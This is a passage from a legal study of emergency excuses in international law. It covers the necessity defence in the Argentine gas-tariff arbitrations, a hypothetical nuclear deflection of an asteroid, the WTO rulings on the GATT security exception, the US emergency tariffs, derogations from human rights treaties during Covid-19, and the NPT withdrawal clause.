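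Whether a measure was the "only way" to protect the state's interest, as Article 25 requires, depends largely on how broadly the measure is described. A government will nearly always have had an alternative to converting particular gas tariffs, but it may have had no alternative to an emergency economic programme. Article 25 does not settle which description to use, and a tribunal that picks the narrow one will rarely excuse a state.

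The CMS tribunal found that Argentina's own policies had contributed significantly to the crisis. The LG&E tribunal expected the investors to prove that Argentina had caused the crisis, and found that they had not. The two tribunals thus effectively put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Reinisch (2006), in *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, asked whether this split was necessary.

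The relation between the treaty's exception clause and the customary excuse explains part of the difference. The two can have different conditions, because only the excuse presupposes a breach. The CMS tribunal nevertheless treated them as one test. Argentina challenged this when it applied to have the award annulled, as Quimbee's *CMS Gas Transmission Co. v. Argentine Republic* describes. In September 2007 the annulment committee agreed that the tribunal had made an error of law, but it could not correct such errors because it was not a court of appeal. It annulled another part of the award but left the $133.2 million in place.

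The Continental Casualty tribunal kept the two defences apart. It interpreted "necessary" in Article XI using the test that trade panels apply to general exceptions, which weighs how much a measure contributes to its aim and whether a reasonable alternative was available. This test is much easier to satisfy than the "only way" requirement. Argentina lost only on a claim about treasury bills that it had restructured in late 2004, well after the worst of the crisis.

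The tribunals also disagreed about whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must still compensate investors. The CMS tribunal thought Argentina might owe compensation even if necessity had excused its breach. The LG&E tribunal made the investors bear their own losses for the excused period, which lasted nearly seventeen months according to the dates in the damages award published by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. The wording of Article 27 allows either answer.

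### A nuclear device against an asteroid

Asteroid 2024 YR4 showed that an impact threat can be discovered with only a few years' warning. Astronomers found it in December 2024 and at first gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin 2026, *Enabling planetary defense*). Later observations ruled the impact out.

Suppose that next time the threat is greater, and a 300-metre asteroid has a 40% chance of striking in two years, somewhere along a corridor that crosses Norland, Sudmark and several other countries. Norland wants to explode a nuclear device near the asteroid. The explosion would vaporise part of the surface, and the material flying off would push the asteroid onto a new path.

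The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a UN-endorsed forum of space agencies, asked a group of legal experts whether this would be lawful. SMPAG (2021) summarises their answers, which are the experts' own views and not those of any government. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. The experts found no exemption for planetary defence, because a nuclear device remains a potential weapon whatever its owner intends. (A device that flew straight from the launch pad to the asteroid might arguably do none of the three forbidden things.)

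The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 leaves less room for Norland's plan. It bans nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in outer space, so the experts concluded that it prohibits the plan. Kendal and colleagues suggest that the treaty may not cover explosions in deep space, because it followed a 1962 American test that damaged satellites and its purpose was to keep radioactivity out of the human environment. They admit that this may not persuade everyone. Their reading is hard to reconcile with the word "any", and Norland would be unwise to rely on it without a plea of necessity as a fallback.

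Norland meets the first condition because the survival of its cities is an essential interest. Peril is harder to establish. SMPAG wants the threat to be "clearly and objectively established". When the chance of impact was 1.3% and the impact was seven years away, the plea would have failed. At 40%, Norland can argue that its case is stronger than Hungary's because astronomers have measured the danger, whereas Hungary could not estimate it at all. A well-founded 40% chance of losing a city is a fact about the present, even if the impact itself is uncertain. However, the Court spoke of distant perils that are certain and inevitable, and an impact with a 40% chance is neither. The commentary's allowance for uncertainty seems to favour Norland, but no court has ruled on a peril stated as a probability.

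The "only way" condition is hard to meet at the same time as the peril condition. With many years of warning, a state can ram an asteroid with a spacecraft, as NASA did in September 2022 to change the orbit of the small asteroid Dimorphos. According to Kendal and colleagues, experts widely consider nuclear devices the only available option if warning is short or the object is more than two kilometres across, though newer methods that break an asteroid into small fragments may change this. Early on, then, the danger is too uncertain and a non-nuclear method is available. Once the danger is certain, a nuclear device may be the only method left, and it may be too late for that to work.

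*Planetary Defense* (2018) examines five possible routes to a lawful nuclear response: necessity, withdrawal from the treaties, suspension by consent, self-defence and authorisation by the UN Security Council. Self-defence looks weak because an asteroid, like Sudmark's laboratory, is not an attacker. But if Norland has time to withdraw or to ask the Council, and does neither, other states can argue that breaking the treaties was not the only way to respond.

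Whether Norland meets the fourth condition depends on where the asteroid might go. An insufficient deflection could move the impact along the corridor from Norland to Sudmark. Norland could then hardly deny that it had impaired an essential interest of Sudmark. If the asteroid were large enough to endanger the whole planet, the interest of the international community would support Norland's case, although other states might still worry about the precedent of a nuclear explosion in space.

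The remaining conditions look easier to meet. The Test Ban Treaty does not expressly exclude necessity, and the ban on nuclear explosions is not among the peremptory norms on the Commission's list. Norland did not cause the asteroid. Sudmark might argue that Norland contributed to the emergency by failing to search the sky or to build a gentler deflector, since the Danube judgment counted omissions as well as acts, but this contribution seems too remote to be substantial.

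Norland probably has a good plea if later observations find that an impact is nearly certain, no other method can work in time, and Norland can show that a failed deflection would not shift the impact to another state. At 40%, it is unclear whether the plea would succeed. Broad support would help Norland, because states that request, join or support the mission give up their right to complain about its illegality. States that object or stay silent keep that right.

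SMPAG also lists distress, which covers action to save lives, as a possible excuse. The Commission's commentary makes this doubtful because it limits distress to people in the particular care of the state's agent, such as the passengers on a damaged aircraft, and leaves general emergencies to necessity.

### Judgment years afterwards

A practical objection is that states cannot get a ruling in time. Hungary stopped work in 1989, and the Court ruled in 1997. Argentina converted the gas tariffs in January 2002, lost to CMS in 2005, and won a partial excuse against LG&E in 2006. In 2002, no lawyer could have told Argentina's finance minister reliably whether the emergency law met Article 25. Norland's position is worse, because the asteroid will have hit or missed long before any hearing, and a court may not have jurisdiction at all.

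One reply is that states consider the compensation they may later owe when they decide how to act. The Danube case provides some evidence for this. The cabinet resolution that suspended the Nagymaros works also told ministers to study the legal consequences and the "procedures for minimising claims for compensation". Hungary then commissioned studies, proposed new terms and offered to pay for Czechoslovakia's losses. The prospect of liability did not stop Hungary from breaking the treaty, but it affected how Hungary did so. The cabinet may also have been trying to reduce the compensation it would have to pay, rather than the harm it would cause.

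The law gives governments some usable advice even without a quick ruling. A government should record its evidence, try the lawful alternatives first, and stop when the danger passes. In LG&E, Argentina was liable again for breaches that continued after the emergency ended in April 2003. Under the commentary, the test is the evidence available at the time, so a government that acted sensibly on a forecast should not lose merely because the forecast proved wrong. But the Argentine awards contradict each other, and a state that expects the outcome to depend on which arbitrators it gets has less reason to follow this advice.

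The prospect of liability can also discourage states from helping. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. Lawyers could dispute whether a spacecraft "causes" the damage done by an asteroid it diverted, but SMPAG thinks it ordinarily would. SMPAG also found no duty to help other states in any particular way. A spacefaring country outside the corridor therefore faces no legal risk if it does nothing, but could owe enormous sums if it tries to help and the asteroid lands somewhere else. Kendal and colleagues suggest that states could share the risk by jointly commissioning a mission, or adopt rules like the domestic laws that protect genuine rescuers. States would have to agree to either before they knew which countries were in the corridor, because afterwards those outside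 it would have much less reason to sign.

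## Who decides whether a security exception applies?

When Hungary pleaded necessity over the Danube dams, the International Court of Justice held that a state is not the sole judge of its own plea. States can agree otherwise in a treaty by including an exception clause that lets the state invoking it decide whether it applies. The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that limits tariffs and discrimination between trading partners. The GATT is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, and WTO members can take complaints against one another to a panel, usually of three people.

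### Three readings of "which it considers"

Paragraph (a) of Article XXI lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) covers action under the UN Charter, such as sanctions that the Security Council has ordered. Most of the argument is about paragraph (b), which lets a state take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials or to traffic in arms and military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

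The word "considers" makes the clause at least partly self-judging. How much of it is self-judging depends on how much of the sentence the phrase "which it considers" covers. In *Russia* (2019), the first WTO ruling on the clause, a panel set out three possible readings.

| "Which it considers" governs | The state decides | A panel can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Only "necessary" | Whether the action is needed | Whether the interest is an essential security interest, and whether the action is on the list |
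| "Necessary" and "essential security interests" | Whether the action is needed, and which interests are essential | Whether the action is on the list |
| All of paragraph (b), including the list | Everything | Nothing |

Suppose Norland stops importing shoes from Sudmark and cites an emergency. On the first reading, a panel can ask whether a domestic supply of shoes is an essential security interest. On the second, it can ask only whether there is an emergency, and on the third, it cannot review the claim at all.

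### What the drafters wanted

A draft from February 1947 did not contain the word "considers". The American delegation added it that summer, after an internal argument that the legal scholar Kenneth Vandevelde reconstructed from the delegation's papers. The WTO panel relied on his account. The War Department's representative wanted each state to have an independent power to interpret the exception. Others thought some countries would abuse such a power, and one delegate said it would be better to "abandon all work on the Charter" than to include it. (The Charter was for a planned trade organisation that never came into being. The GATT took its security clause from there.)

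The delegation also considered a wording that covered any action a state "may consider to be necessary and to relate to" the listed subjects, which would have made the whole clause self-judging. The delegates who wanted some outside review won the vote.

In July 1947 the Dutch delegate asked what the security exception meant by an "emergency in international relations". He wanted to know whether he could protect his country's farmers on the grounds that several peace treaties were still unsigned. The American delegate replied that a looser text would permit "anything under the sun", and that his government had in mind the two years before it entered the Second World War. He also assured Australia that the ordinary complaints procedure would apply to the exception.

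This history favours review, but it is not conclusive. The internal papers show what one delegation wanted, and the other governments agreed to the treaty's words, not to the American minutes. The assurance to Australia was also ambiguous, because the American delegate added that nobody could claim that an action under the clause violated the Charter, though a state harmed by it could seek some kind of redress.

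### Decades of restraint

Governments rarely invoked the security exception for seventy years, according to *The Security Exception in WTO Law* (Voon, 2019). In 1975, Sweden used it to limit imports of leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots, arguing that it had to be able to make its own footwear in a war. Other governments doubted this, and Sweden dropped the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in 1977. Austria restricted penicillin imports on similar grounds until 1990, although a GATT group had pointed out in 1971 that other countries managed without such a rule.

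Most cases under the emergency wording were more serious. During the Falklands War of 1982, the European Communities, Canada and Australia stopped imports from Argentina and said they needed nobody's approval. Spain accepted that Britain could use the exception but doubted that countries outside the war could. Argentina asked for a formal interpretation of Article XXI. Instead, it got a decision that governments should keep each other informed about security measures until they agreed on an interpretation, which they have never done.

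The restraint was partly due to procedure. Until 1989 a complaint went to a panel only if every government agreed, including the one accused, so a state that invoked the exception seldom had to defend it. The WTO panel surveyed these episodes and found no common understanding of the clause. It noted that most invocations of the emergency wording concerned armed conflict or an acute crisis rather than disguised protectionism, but gave this no legal weight.

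### Ukrainian goods on Russian roads

In 2014 Ukraine's government changed, Russia annexed Crimea, and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. Russia then restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods across its territory. From January 2016, it let lorries and trains bound from Ukraine to Kazakhstan enter only from Belarus, with special seals and registration cards. From July, it banned many goods from making the journey at all. Ukraine complained to the WTO that September.

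Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction because Russia had invoked Article XXI. It did not try to show that the restrictions complied with ordinary trade rules. The panel replied that a tribunal has the power to determine its own jurisdiction, and that the WTO's rules on disputes make no special provision for Article XXI. The panel had to interpret the article to decide whether Russia's plea could end the case.

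The panel first rejected the widest reading, under which a state alone decides whether its action falls within the list in paragraph (b). The list exists to limit a state's discretion, and under that reading it would limit nothing. Whether a war is going on, and whether a state acted during it, are questions of fact. The panel also thought that states could hardly have meant their trade duties to depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will" of each member. Whether an emergency exists is therefore an objective question that a panel can answer.

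The panel defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels do not qualify, however serious, unless they raise defence, military or public-order interests. This definition fits catastrophes without an enemy rather badly. A pandemic that brought down governments might meet it, but one that killed many people in otherwise orderly countries might not. (The GATT has a separate exception for measures necessary to protect life and health. It does not contain the words "it considers", so a panel can review those measures more closely.)

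Russia refused to describe its emergency, saying it could not disclose the information. It posed a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, refugees, loss of control over a border, and sanctions. When asked how hypothetical this was, it pointed to a passage in one of Ukraine's own trade reports about Crimea and the war in the east. The panel accepted this as enough. The UN General Assembly had recognised by December 2016 that the situation involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia.

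The panel held that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency, so Russia could rely on a conflict that it had largely caused. On this point, the exception clause is much more permissive than the defence of necessity, which a state cannot invoke if it contributed substantially to the crisis.

Last, the panel reviewed whether Russia had acted in good faith. Each state generally defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so honestly and may not simply relabel its trade interests. It must explain those interests, giving more detail the further the emergency is from war. The panel found Russia's explanation "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict was so close to war. The measures must also be plausible as protection for those interests, so the panel asked whether they were so remote from the emergency, or so unrelated to it, that Russia could not plausibly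 have adopted them for its security. Restrictions on traffic across a border with a hostile neighbour easily met this test. The panel left Russia to decide whether they were necessary.

Russia therefore won, although the panel added that in normal times Ukraine would have had a good initial case that the restrictions broke the transit rules. The panel had established that it could review a security claim, but its review did not change the outcome of this case.

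### Saudi Arabia, steel and Hong Kong

Three later rulings showed that states invoking a security exception could lose. The first came in June 2020. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) includes it as one of two WTO rulings in its teaching materials on security exceptions. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017 and accused it of supporting terrorism. Saudi Arabia then prevented beIN, a Qatari broadcaster, from hiring Saudi lawyers to protect its copyrights, and did not prosecute beoutQ, a pirate service that retransmitted beIN's programmes. Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which has a security exception worded almost exactly like Article XXI.

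The panel followed the steps of the Russian case. It found an emergency and accepted that a government which had cut all contact with Qatar might plausibly keep Qatari companies away from Saudi lawyers and courts. But Saudi Arabia failed part of the good-faith review, even though it is a weak test, because the panel could not see how leaving a commercial pirate unpunished helped protect against terrorism.

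The United States failed at an earlier step. In 2018 it imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case, and the panels reported in December 2022. The United States cited statements of concern about global excess steelmaking capacity from the G7 governments and the chair of an OECD ministerial meeting. In the Chinese case, the WTO (2022) panel did not find that the excess capacity amounted to a war or other emergency in international relations, and it recommended that the United States bring the tariffs into line with the GATT. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows trade talks, reports the same finding and recommendation in all four cases.

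Later that month another panel ruled against an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The panel accepted that the United States had serious concerns about the loss of freedoms in Hong Kong, but did not think the situation was grave enough to be an emergency in international relations.

| Ruling | Was there an emergency? | Was the link to security plausible? | What happened to the report |
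|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2019 | Yes | Yes | WTO members adopted it |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Yes | Yes for the restrictions on beIN, no for the failure to prosecute | Saudi Arabia appealed, and Qatar later dropped the case |
| US steel and aluminium, 2022 | No | Not decided | The United States appealed |
| US labels for Hong Kong goods, 2022 | No | Not decided | The United States appealed |

### The case for and against a wholly self-judging clause

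The United States has long held that Article XXI lets the state that invokes it decide entirely for itself whether it applies. In 1982 it told the other GATT governments that no country could take part if that meant giving up every means of protecting itself except military force. In the Russian case, where it was a third party, it first wrote that the panel had no authority to review the matter. It later conceded jurisdiction but called the dispute "non-justiciable", meaning that a panel had no legal criteria for judging it. *United States* (2019), a submission by the Office of the US Trade Representative in the steel case, argues that a panel may find only that the state has invoked the exception.

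In another submission, *United States*, USTR also argues from grammar that the words "taken in time of" describe the state's action and not its interests. The exception would then cover any action that a state considers necessary and takes during an emergency. This reading seems grammatically right, but it doesn't settle who decides whether there is an emergency, just as letting a tenant do whatever she considers necessary in a fire doesn't let her decide whether there is one.

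A better argument starts from paragraph (a), which lets a state keep its security information secret. Suppose Norland's only evidence that Sudmark is planning an attack comes from a spy. A panel would have to take Norland's word or rule against it for keeping a secret that the treaty allows it to keep. The panel in the Russian case did not face this problem because the war was public knowledge, but many of the most dangerous threats are not publicly known.

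The European Union reads the clause more narrowly. According to Voon, it argues that "which it considers" governs only the word "necessary", and that a panel should still ask whether the state could plausibly consider its action necessary. The best argument for some review, which the panel accepted in 2019, is that the list in paragraph (b) serves no purpose if a state can decide for itself that a trade deficit is an emergency. A defender of the American view can answer that the list still guides governments that act in good faith. But governments can omit the list when they want to, as the United States, Canada and Mexico did in the trade agreement they signed in 2018. Under that agreement, each may take whatever measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests.

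States have also found it hard to maintain the wholly self-judging reading when they are the ones bringing a complaint. Voon points out that Russia challenged the American steel tariffs while denying that a panel could examine its own restrictions on Ukraine.

On balance, the list and the 1947 vote suggest that the treaty is better read as allowing review. Secrecy is a good reason for panels to be lenient, which the plausibility test already allows, but a weaker reason for having no panel at all. Voon, who wrote two months before the ruling on Russia, thought deferential good-faith review was the only feasible option if a panel had to decide. She also discusses a compromise proposed by some scholars, in which the injured state alleges no breach but complains that it has lost trade benefits. If it wins, the other state may keep its measure but must offer a satisfactory adjustment. This is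 close to what the American delegate told Australia in 1947, and it would put some of the cost of an emergency on the state that declares it. However, Voon warns that the security exception might still apply to such a complaint.

### How the International Court of Justice reads such clauses

The International Court of Justice has interpreted security exceptions both with and without the words "it considers". In 1986 it decided Nicaragua's case over American support for armed rebels, the mining of Nicaraguan harbours, and the trade embargo that President Reagan had imposed in May 1985. A 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries made an exception for measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The Court contrasted this with the GATT, which exempts action that a party "considers necessary", and held that the measures had to be necessary in fact, not just in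 the view of the United States. It found that mining harbours could not possibly qualify. It also rejected the embargo, because the United States had been criticising the same Nicaraguan policies for four years and the Court saw no evidence that they had become a threat to essential American interests in May 1985.

Nicaragua also challenged the embargo under the GATT. The United States agreed to a panel only on the condition that the panel not examine the use of Article XXI, the GATT's security exception, and governments never adopted the panel's report. The Court reviewed the same embargo under the clause without "considers" and found a breach. The difference in wording only partly explains the different outcomes, since the Court had jurisdiction without needing the United States to agree to its terms of reference.

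*Oil Platforms* (2003) concerned a similar clause in a 1955 treaty between the United States and Iran. American forces had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after attacks on shipping in the Persian Gulf. The Court again treated necessity as an objective test and found that the United States had failed it. Iran still lost its claim because the platforms were not supplying any trade between the two countries at the time, so the attacks had not infringed the freedom of commerce the treaty protected.

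The Court considered a self-judging clause in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). Djibouti had asked for the French investigation file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who died in Djibouti in 1995. A treaty on legal assistance allowed France to refuse a request if it considered that compliance was likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. The Court accepted that this gave France very wide discretion, but held that France had to use it in good faith. A French judge had refused the request because the file contained secret intelligence documents, and the Court thought this reason fell within the clause. France still broke the treaty, because a separate article required it to give Djibouti its reasons and it had not done so.

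The WTO panel in the Russian case said that *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* had no bearing on Article XXI, because the treaty clauses in those cases lacked the words "which it considers". *Djibouti v. France* is a closer parallel. There the International Court of Justice, like the panel, left the state a wide choice and checked whether it had used that choice in good faith. This suggests that a state which wants no review should not rely on the words "it considers" alone.

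### Appeals to a body that cannot sit

A WTO panel report binds the parties only after the WTO's members adopt it. Adoption is normally automatic, since only a consensus of the members can prevent it. But if one side appeals, they can't adopt the report until the Appellate Body has decided. Three Appellate Body members must hear each appeal, but the body has had fewer than three since December 2019 and now has none, because the United States blocked all new appointments.

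A state that loses can therefore appeal to an Appellate Body that has no members. The panel's report is then not adopted, so the state has no duty to carry it out and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate. Saudi Arabia appealed in this way in July 2020, and the United States did so in January 2023 after losing the steel and Hong Kong cases. FX Empire's *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified* says such an appeal goes into a "legal void". It quotes the US Trade Representative's office as saying that it did not intend to remove the tariffs as a result of the rulings.

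Of these rulings, only the one on Russia became binding, and Russia, which had invoked the exception, won that case. In terms of the three senses of "bind", Article XXI is still valid law for every WTO member, and a panel can still review how a member uses it, but a member that loses can prevent the ruling from taking effect unless it has agreed to some other form of appeal.

### Tariffs by declared emergency

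In 2025 the United States based much of its trade policy on declared emergencies. On 1 February President Trump declared emergencies that largely concerned illegal drugs and imposed tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. On 2 April he declared another over America's trade deficits and imposed tariffs on nearly every country. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that he relied on a 1977 statute that no president had used for tariffs before. The American Society of International Law reports rates of up to 25% for Canada and Mexico, up to 145% for some Chinese goods and at least 10% for all trading partners.

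The trade-deficit emergency would almost certainly fail the test from the Russian case. A deficit is an economic difference, and calling it a security problem is very close to the relabelling that the panel described as a glaring example of bad faith. The drug emergencies have a better chance because trafficking affects public order, but a panel might doubt that trafficking through Canada amounts to an emergency in international relations, or that a general tariff is a plausible response to it. China, Canada and Brazil have complained to the WTO, but the United States could block any ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

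The US Supreme Court stopped these tariffs instead, holding by six votes to three on 20 February 2026 that the statute does not authorise tariffs. The statute allows a president to "regulate" imports in an emergency, and the majority held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* puts the sum the government had collected at more than $130 billion. Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* reports that the government is contesting a lower court's order to refund every importer who paid.

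The decision was about the division of power between the president and Congress. The majority did not decide whether the emergencies were real or apply Article XXI. It distinguished the 1977 statute from the law behind the steel tariffs, which allows the president to take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports. The president kept emergency powers in other areas. Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break* reports that the Court of International Trade, which hears American customs cases, let the president use the 1977 statute to end duty-free treatment of low-value parcels.

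Within hours of the Supreme Court's ruling, the administration imposed new tariffs under a law that allows up to 15% for 150 days to address balance-of-payments problems. After that, Congress must approve them. The trade court ruled against these tariffs too, but an appeals court let the government keep collecting them at 10% while the case continued, as ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026) reported in June. They were due to expire on 24 July. Article XXI has no such time limit, so a state can rely on the security exception for as long as the emergency lasts, and in practice until someone can make it stop.

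WTO members could settle the meaning of Article XXI themselves, since a three-quarters majority can adopt a binding interpretation. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) records that their trade ministers' conference in Cameroon in March 2026 closed without a joint declaration or agreement on its main priorities. Goh's *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations* (2026) lists three decisions that ministers did adopt, on fishing subsidies, small economies and special treatment for developing countries, none of which concerns the security exception. In the WTO's *MC14 Chairperson's Summary* (2026), the Cameroonian chair recommended that members keep working on a general reform plan, with the aim of adopting it in May.

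## Can a state suspend or leave a treaty in an emergency?

Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception in trade law, does not require a state to give notice or set an end date. Derogation and withdrawal clauses are more formal. Human rights treaties rely mainly on derogation clauses, which require a state to announce which duties it is suspending. Arms control treaties rely on withdrawal clauses, which usually require a state to wait months before its obligations end. In 2025 Ukraine tried to suspend a weapons treaty that allows only withdrawal, and the other parties rejected the attempt.

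### How derogation works

The best-known derogation clauses are Article 4 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, and Article 15 of the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe.

| | Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, officially proclaimed at home | War or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation |
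| Measures allowed | Only what the situation strictly requires, without discrimination based solely on race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin | Only what the situation strictly requires |
| Notice | Immediately, to the other parties through the UN Secretary-General, naming the suspended provisions and the reasons | To the Council of Europe's Secretary General, giving the measures and the reasons |
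| Rights no state may suspend | Life; freedom from torture, slavery, jail for debt and retroactive punishment; recognition as a person in law; freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war; freedom from torture, slavery and retroactive punishment |
| Review | The Human Rights Committee, a group of experts whose findings are not formally binding | The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding |

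"Strictly requires" is a demanding test because many rights already allow restrictions in ordinary times. A government can ban a large gathering to protect public health without derogating. A state may derogate only if these ordinary restrictions are plainly inadequate, according to a 2025 final report by the International Law Association, a learned society of international lawyers. The measures must also apply only where and while the emergency requires them. In 2015 Ukraine confined its derogation to Crimea and its eastern regions. It extended the derogation to the whole country only after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, with a notice that listed curfews, controls on movement and the seizure of property.

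Sheeran (2013), in *Reconceptualizing States of Emergency under International Human Rights Law*, found that review bodies seldom reject a state's claim that an emergency exists and prefer to ask whether its measures were proportionate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial if it could not deport them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the threat was an emergency, although no attack had yet taken place in Britain when it derogated. But the court found the detentions disproportionate because the law left free some British citizens who posed the same danger. The court accepted a feared future harm more readily than the International Court of Justice had in Hungary's case over the Danube dams, so a government that fears a disaster may find it easier to derogate than to plead necessity.

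States have had much less success defending the measures themselves. According to the International Law Association, the Human Rights Committee has never found emergency measures justified under Article 4, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has never done so under a similar clause in the American Convention on Human Rights. Victims are more likely to bring cases about the worst measures, so this record doesn't show that every derogation was excessive.

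Sheeran proposes that governments, rather than courts, should formally decide whether an emergency exists, as a political question, and that courts should review the government's notice and its measures. Courts would then no longer have to endorse dubious claims of emergency, and their judgments would need to change little in substance. The proposal's weakness is that it depends on how carefully courts examine the measures. Measures taken without a real emergency should fail that examination, but a deferential court might uphold them.

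Two British cases suggest that giving notice of a derogation once helped a state in court. In *Brogan* (1988) the European Court found a breach because police in Northern Ireland had held terrorism suspects without bringing them promptly before a judge. Britain then derogated, and in *Brannigan and McBride* (1993) the court accepted a similar practice as a proportionate response to the emergency. The court has since become stricter with states that derogate, and it now also takes an emergency into account when a state has not derogated. The International Law Association therefore thinks notice would now change the outcome of few cases. This leaves governments with little legal reason to give notice.

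### Derogations during Covid-19

The pandemic gave nearly every government the same emergency at the same time. By 5 May 2020, states had filed 36 derogation notices, as the International Law Association (2020) recorded in its interim report. In the end, 107 states declared an emergency at home, but only 31 notified an international human rights body, or 29% of them. (A state can file under more than one treaty, so there were more notices than states.)

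Albania, Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Moldova, North Macedonia, Romania, San Marino and Serbia derogated from the European Convention. France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom did not derogate, although they kept most of their populations at home for weeks. Ten states derogated from the American Convention, but only Chile, Ecuador, Guatemala and Peru also notified the United Nations under the Covenant.

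A state that restricted rights during the pandemic without derogating did not necessarily break the treaty. The International Law Association concludes that derogation is a right and not a duty, so a state may remain bound by the whole treaty and defend its measures under the limits on rights that the treaty ordinarily allows. The Human Rights Committee said early in the pandemic that it preferred this course where possible. Belgium and Lithuania considered derogating and decided that the ordinary limits were enough. Other governments gave no such explanation. Many states with drastic restrictions never derogated, while a few with milder ones did.

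The legal consequences of restricting rights without declaring a derogation are still unclear. In 2022 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland's ban on public gatherings had been disproportionate, noting that Switzerland had not derogated and therefore had to comply in full with the right of assembly. But in 2023 the court's Grand Chamber dismissed the complaint because the trade union that brought it had not first gone to the Swiss courts.

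The notices that did arrive were often poor. Some came weeks or months late, and only 15 of the 22 states that derogated from the Covenant over Covid-19 said what measures they had taken.

### Who derogates, and how to get better notices

In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss used data on emergencies and derogations from 1976 to 2007 to study why governments derogate. They found that governments were more likely to do so where voters could remove them and courts could check them. They suggest that governments file notices of derogation for a domestic audience, to gain some legal leeway and to tell judges, voters and interest groups that the restrictions are lawful and temporary.

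If this is right, the derogation system gets most of its information from governments that already face scrutiny. A ruler who faces no independent courts and has no prospect of losing an election gains little from filing a derogation notice. Russia neither declared an emergency nor derogated during the Second Chechen War, which began in 1999. The International Law Association thinks Russia probably did neither because it did not want to admit that there was an armed conflict.

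Helfer's *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties* (2021), which the International Law Association cites throughout its final report, found that governments of all types suspend rights at home far more often than they formally derogate from treaties. Their notices of derogation tend to be late, brief and vague about which rights they suspend. Helfer wants treaty bodies to review derogations robustly, because a notice is of little use if nobody examines it.

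The Association recommends that a notice of derogation list the suspended provisions and give an end date, and that the official who receives it ask for more information if it is unclear. It also recommends that a government publish an assessment, before derogating, of whether the ordinary limits on rights would be enough. Finally, it recommends that UN treaty bodies make all states report on their emergencies, whether or not they have declared or notified them.

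The end date matters because neither Article 4 nor Article 15 sets a maximum length. Many national constitutions have a sunset rule, which ends an emergency on a fixed date unless someone renews it, but governments have often been less strict in practice. Algeria's state of emergency lasted 19 years, until 2011. The recommendation to report undeclared emergencies is probably the most useful, because it is the only one that covers governments that don't announce their emergencies. However, those governments could also leave the emergency out of their reports.

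### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, or NPT, all parties except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. There is no derogation clause. A party that wants to be released has to leave, under Article X, which works like this:

- **Who decides.** The departing state does. It may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its country's supreme interests.
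- **Whom it must tell.** It must notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council.
- **What it must state.** The notice must describe the events that the state regards as having jeopardised those interests.
- **How long it must wait.** The withdrawal takes effect three months after notice.

No other state has to approve a withdrawal under Article X. In the GATT's security exception, "considers" comes in the middle of the sentence, so lawyers could argue about how much of the sentence it governs. In Article X, "decides" comes before all the conditions, so the clause seems more self-judging. A state must still act in good faith, and it must describe the events, which gives other governments something to dispute. A party that cited a quarrel over fishing rights would plainly be outside the clause.

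The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which conflicted with Norland's plan to deflect an asteroid with a nuclear device, also allows withdrawal for extraordinary events on three months' notice. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice but no reason. Norland would have time to leave both, since the impact is two years away.

### North Korea's two notices

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and it has done so twice. It first gave notice on 12 March 1993, citing joint US-South Korean military exercises and the conduct of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had demanded access to two suspect sites. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider. After talks with the United States, North Korea announced on 11 June, a day before the three-month notice period ended, that it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it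 considered necessary.

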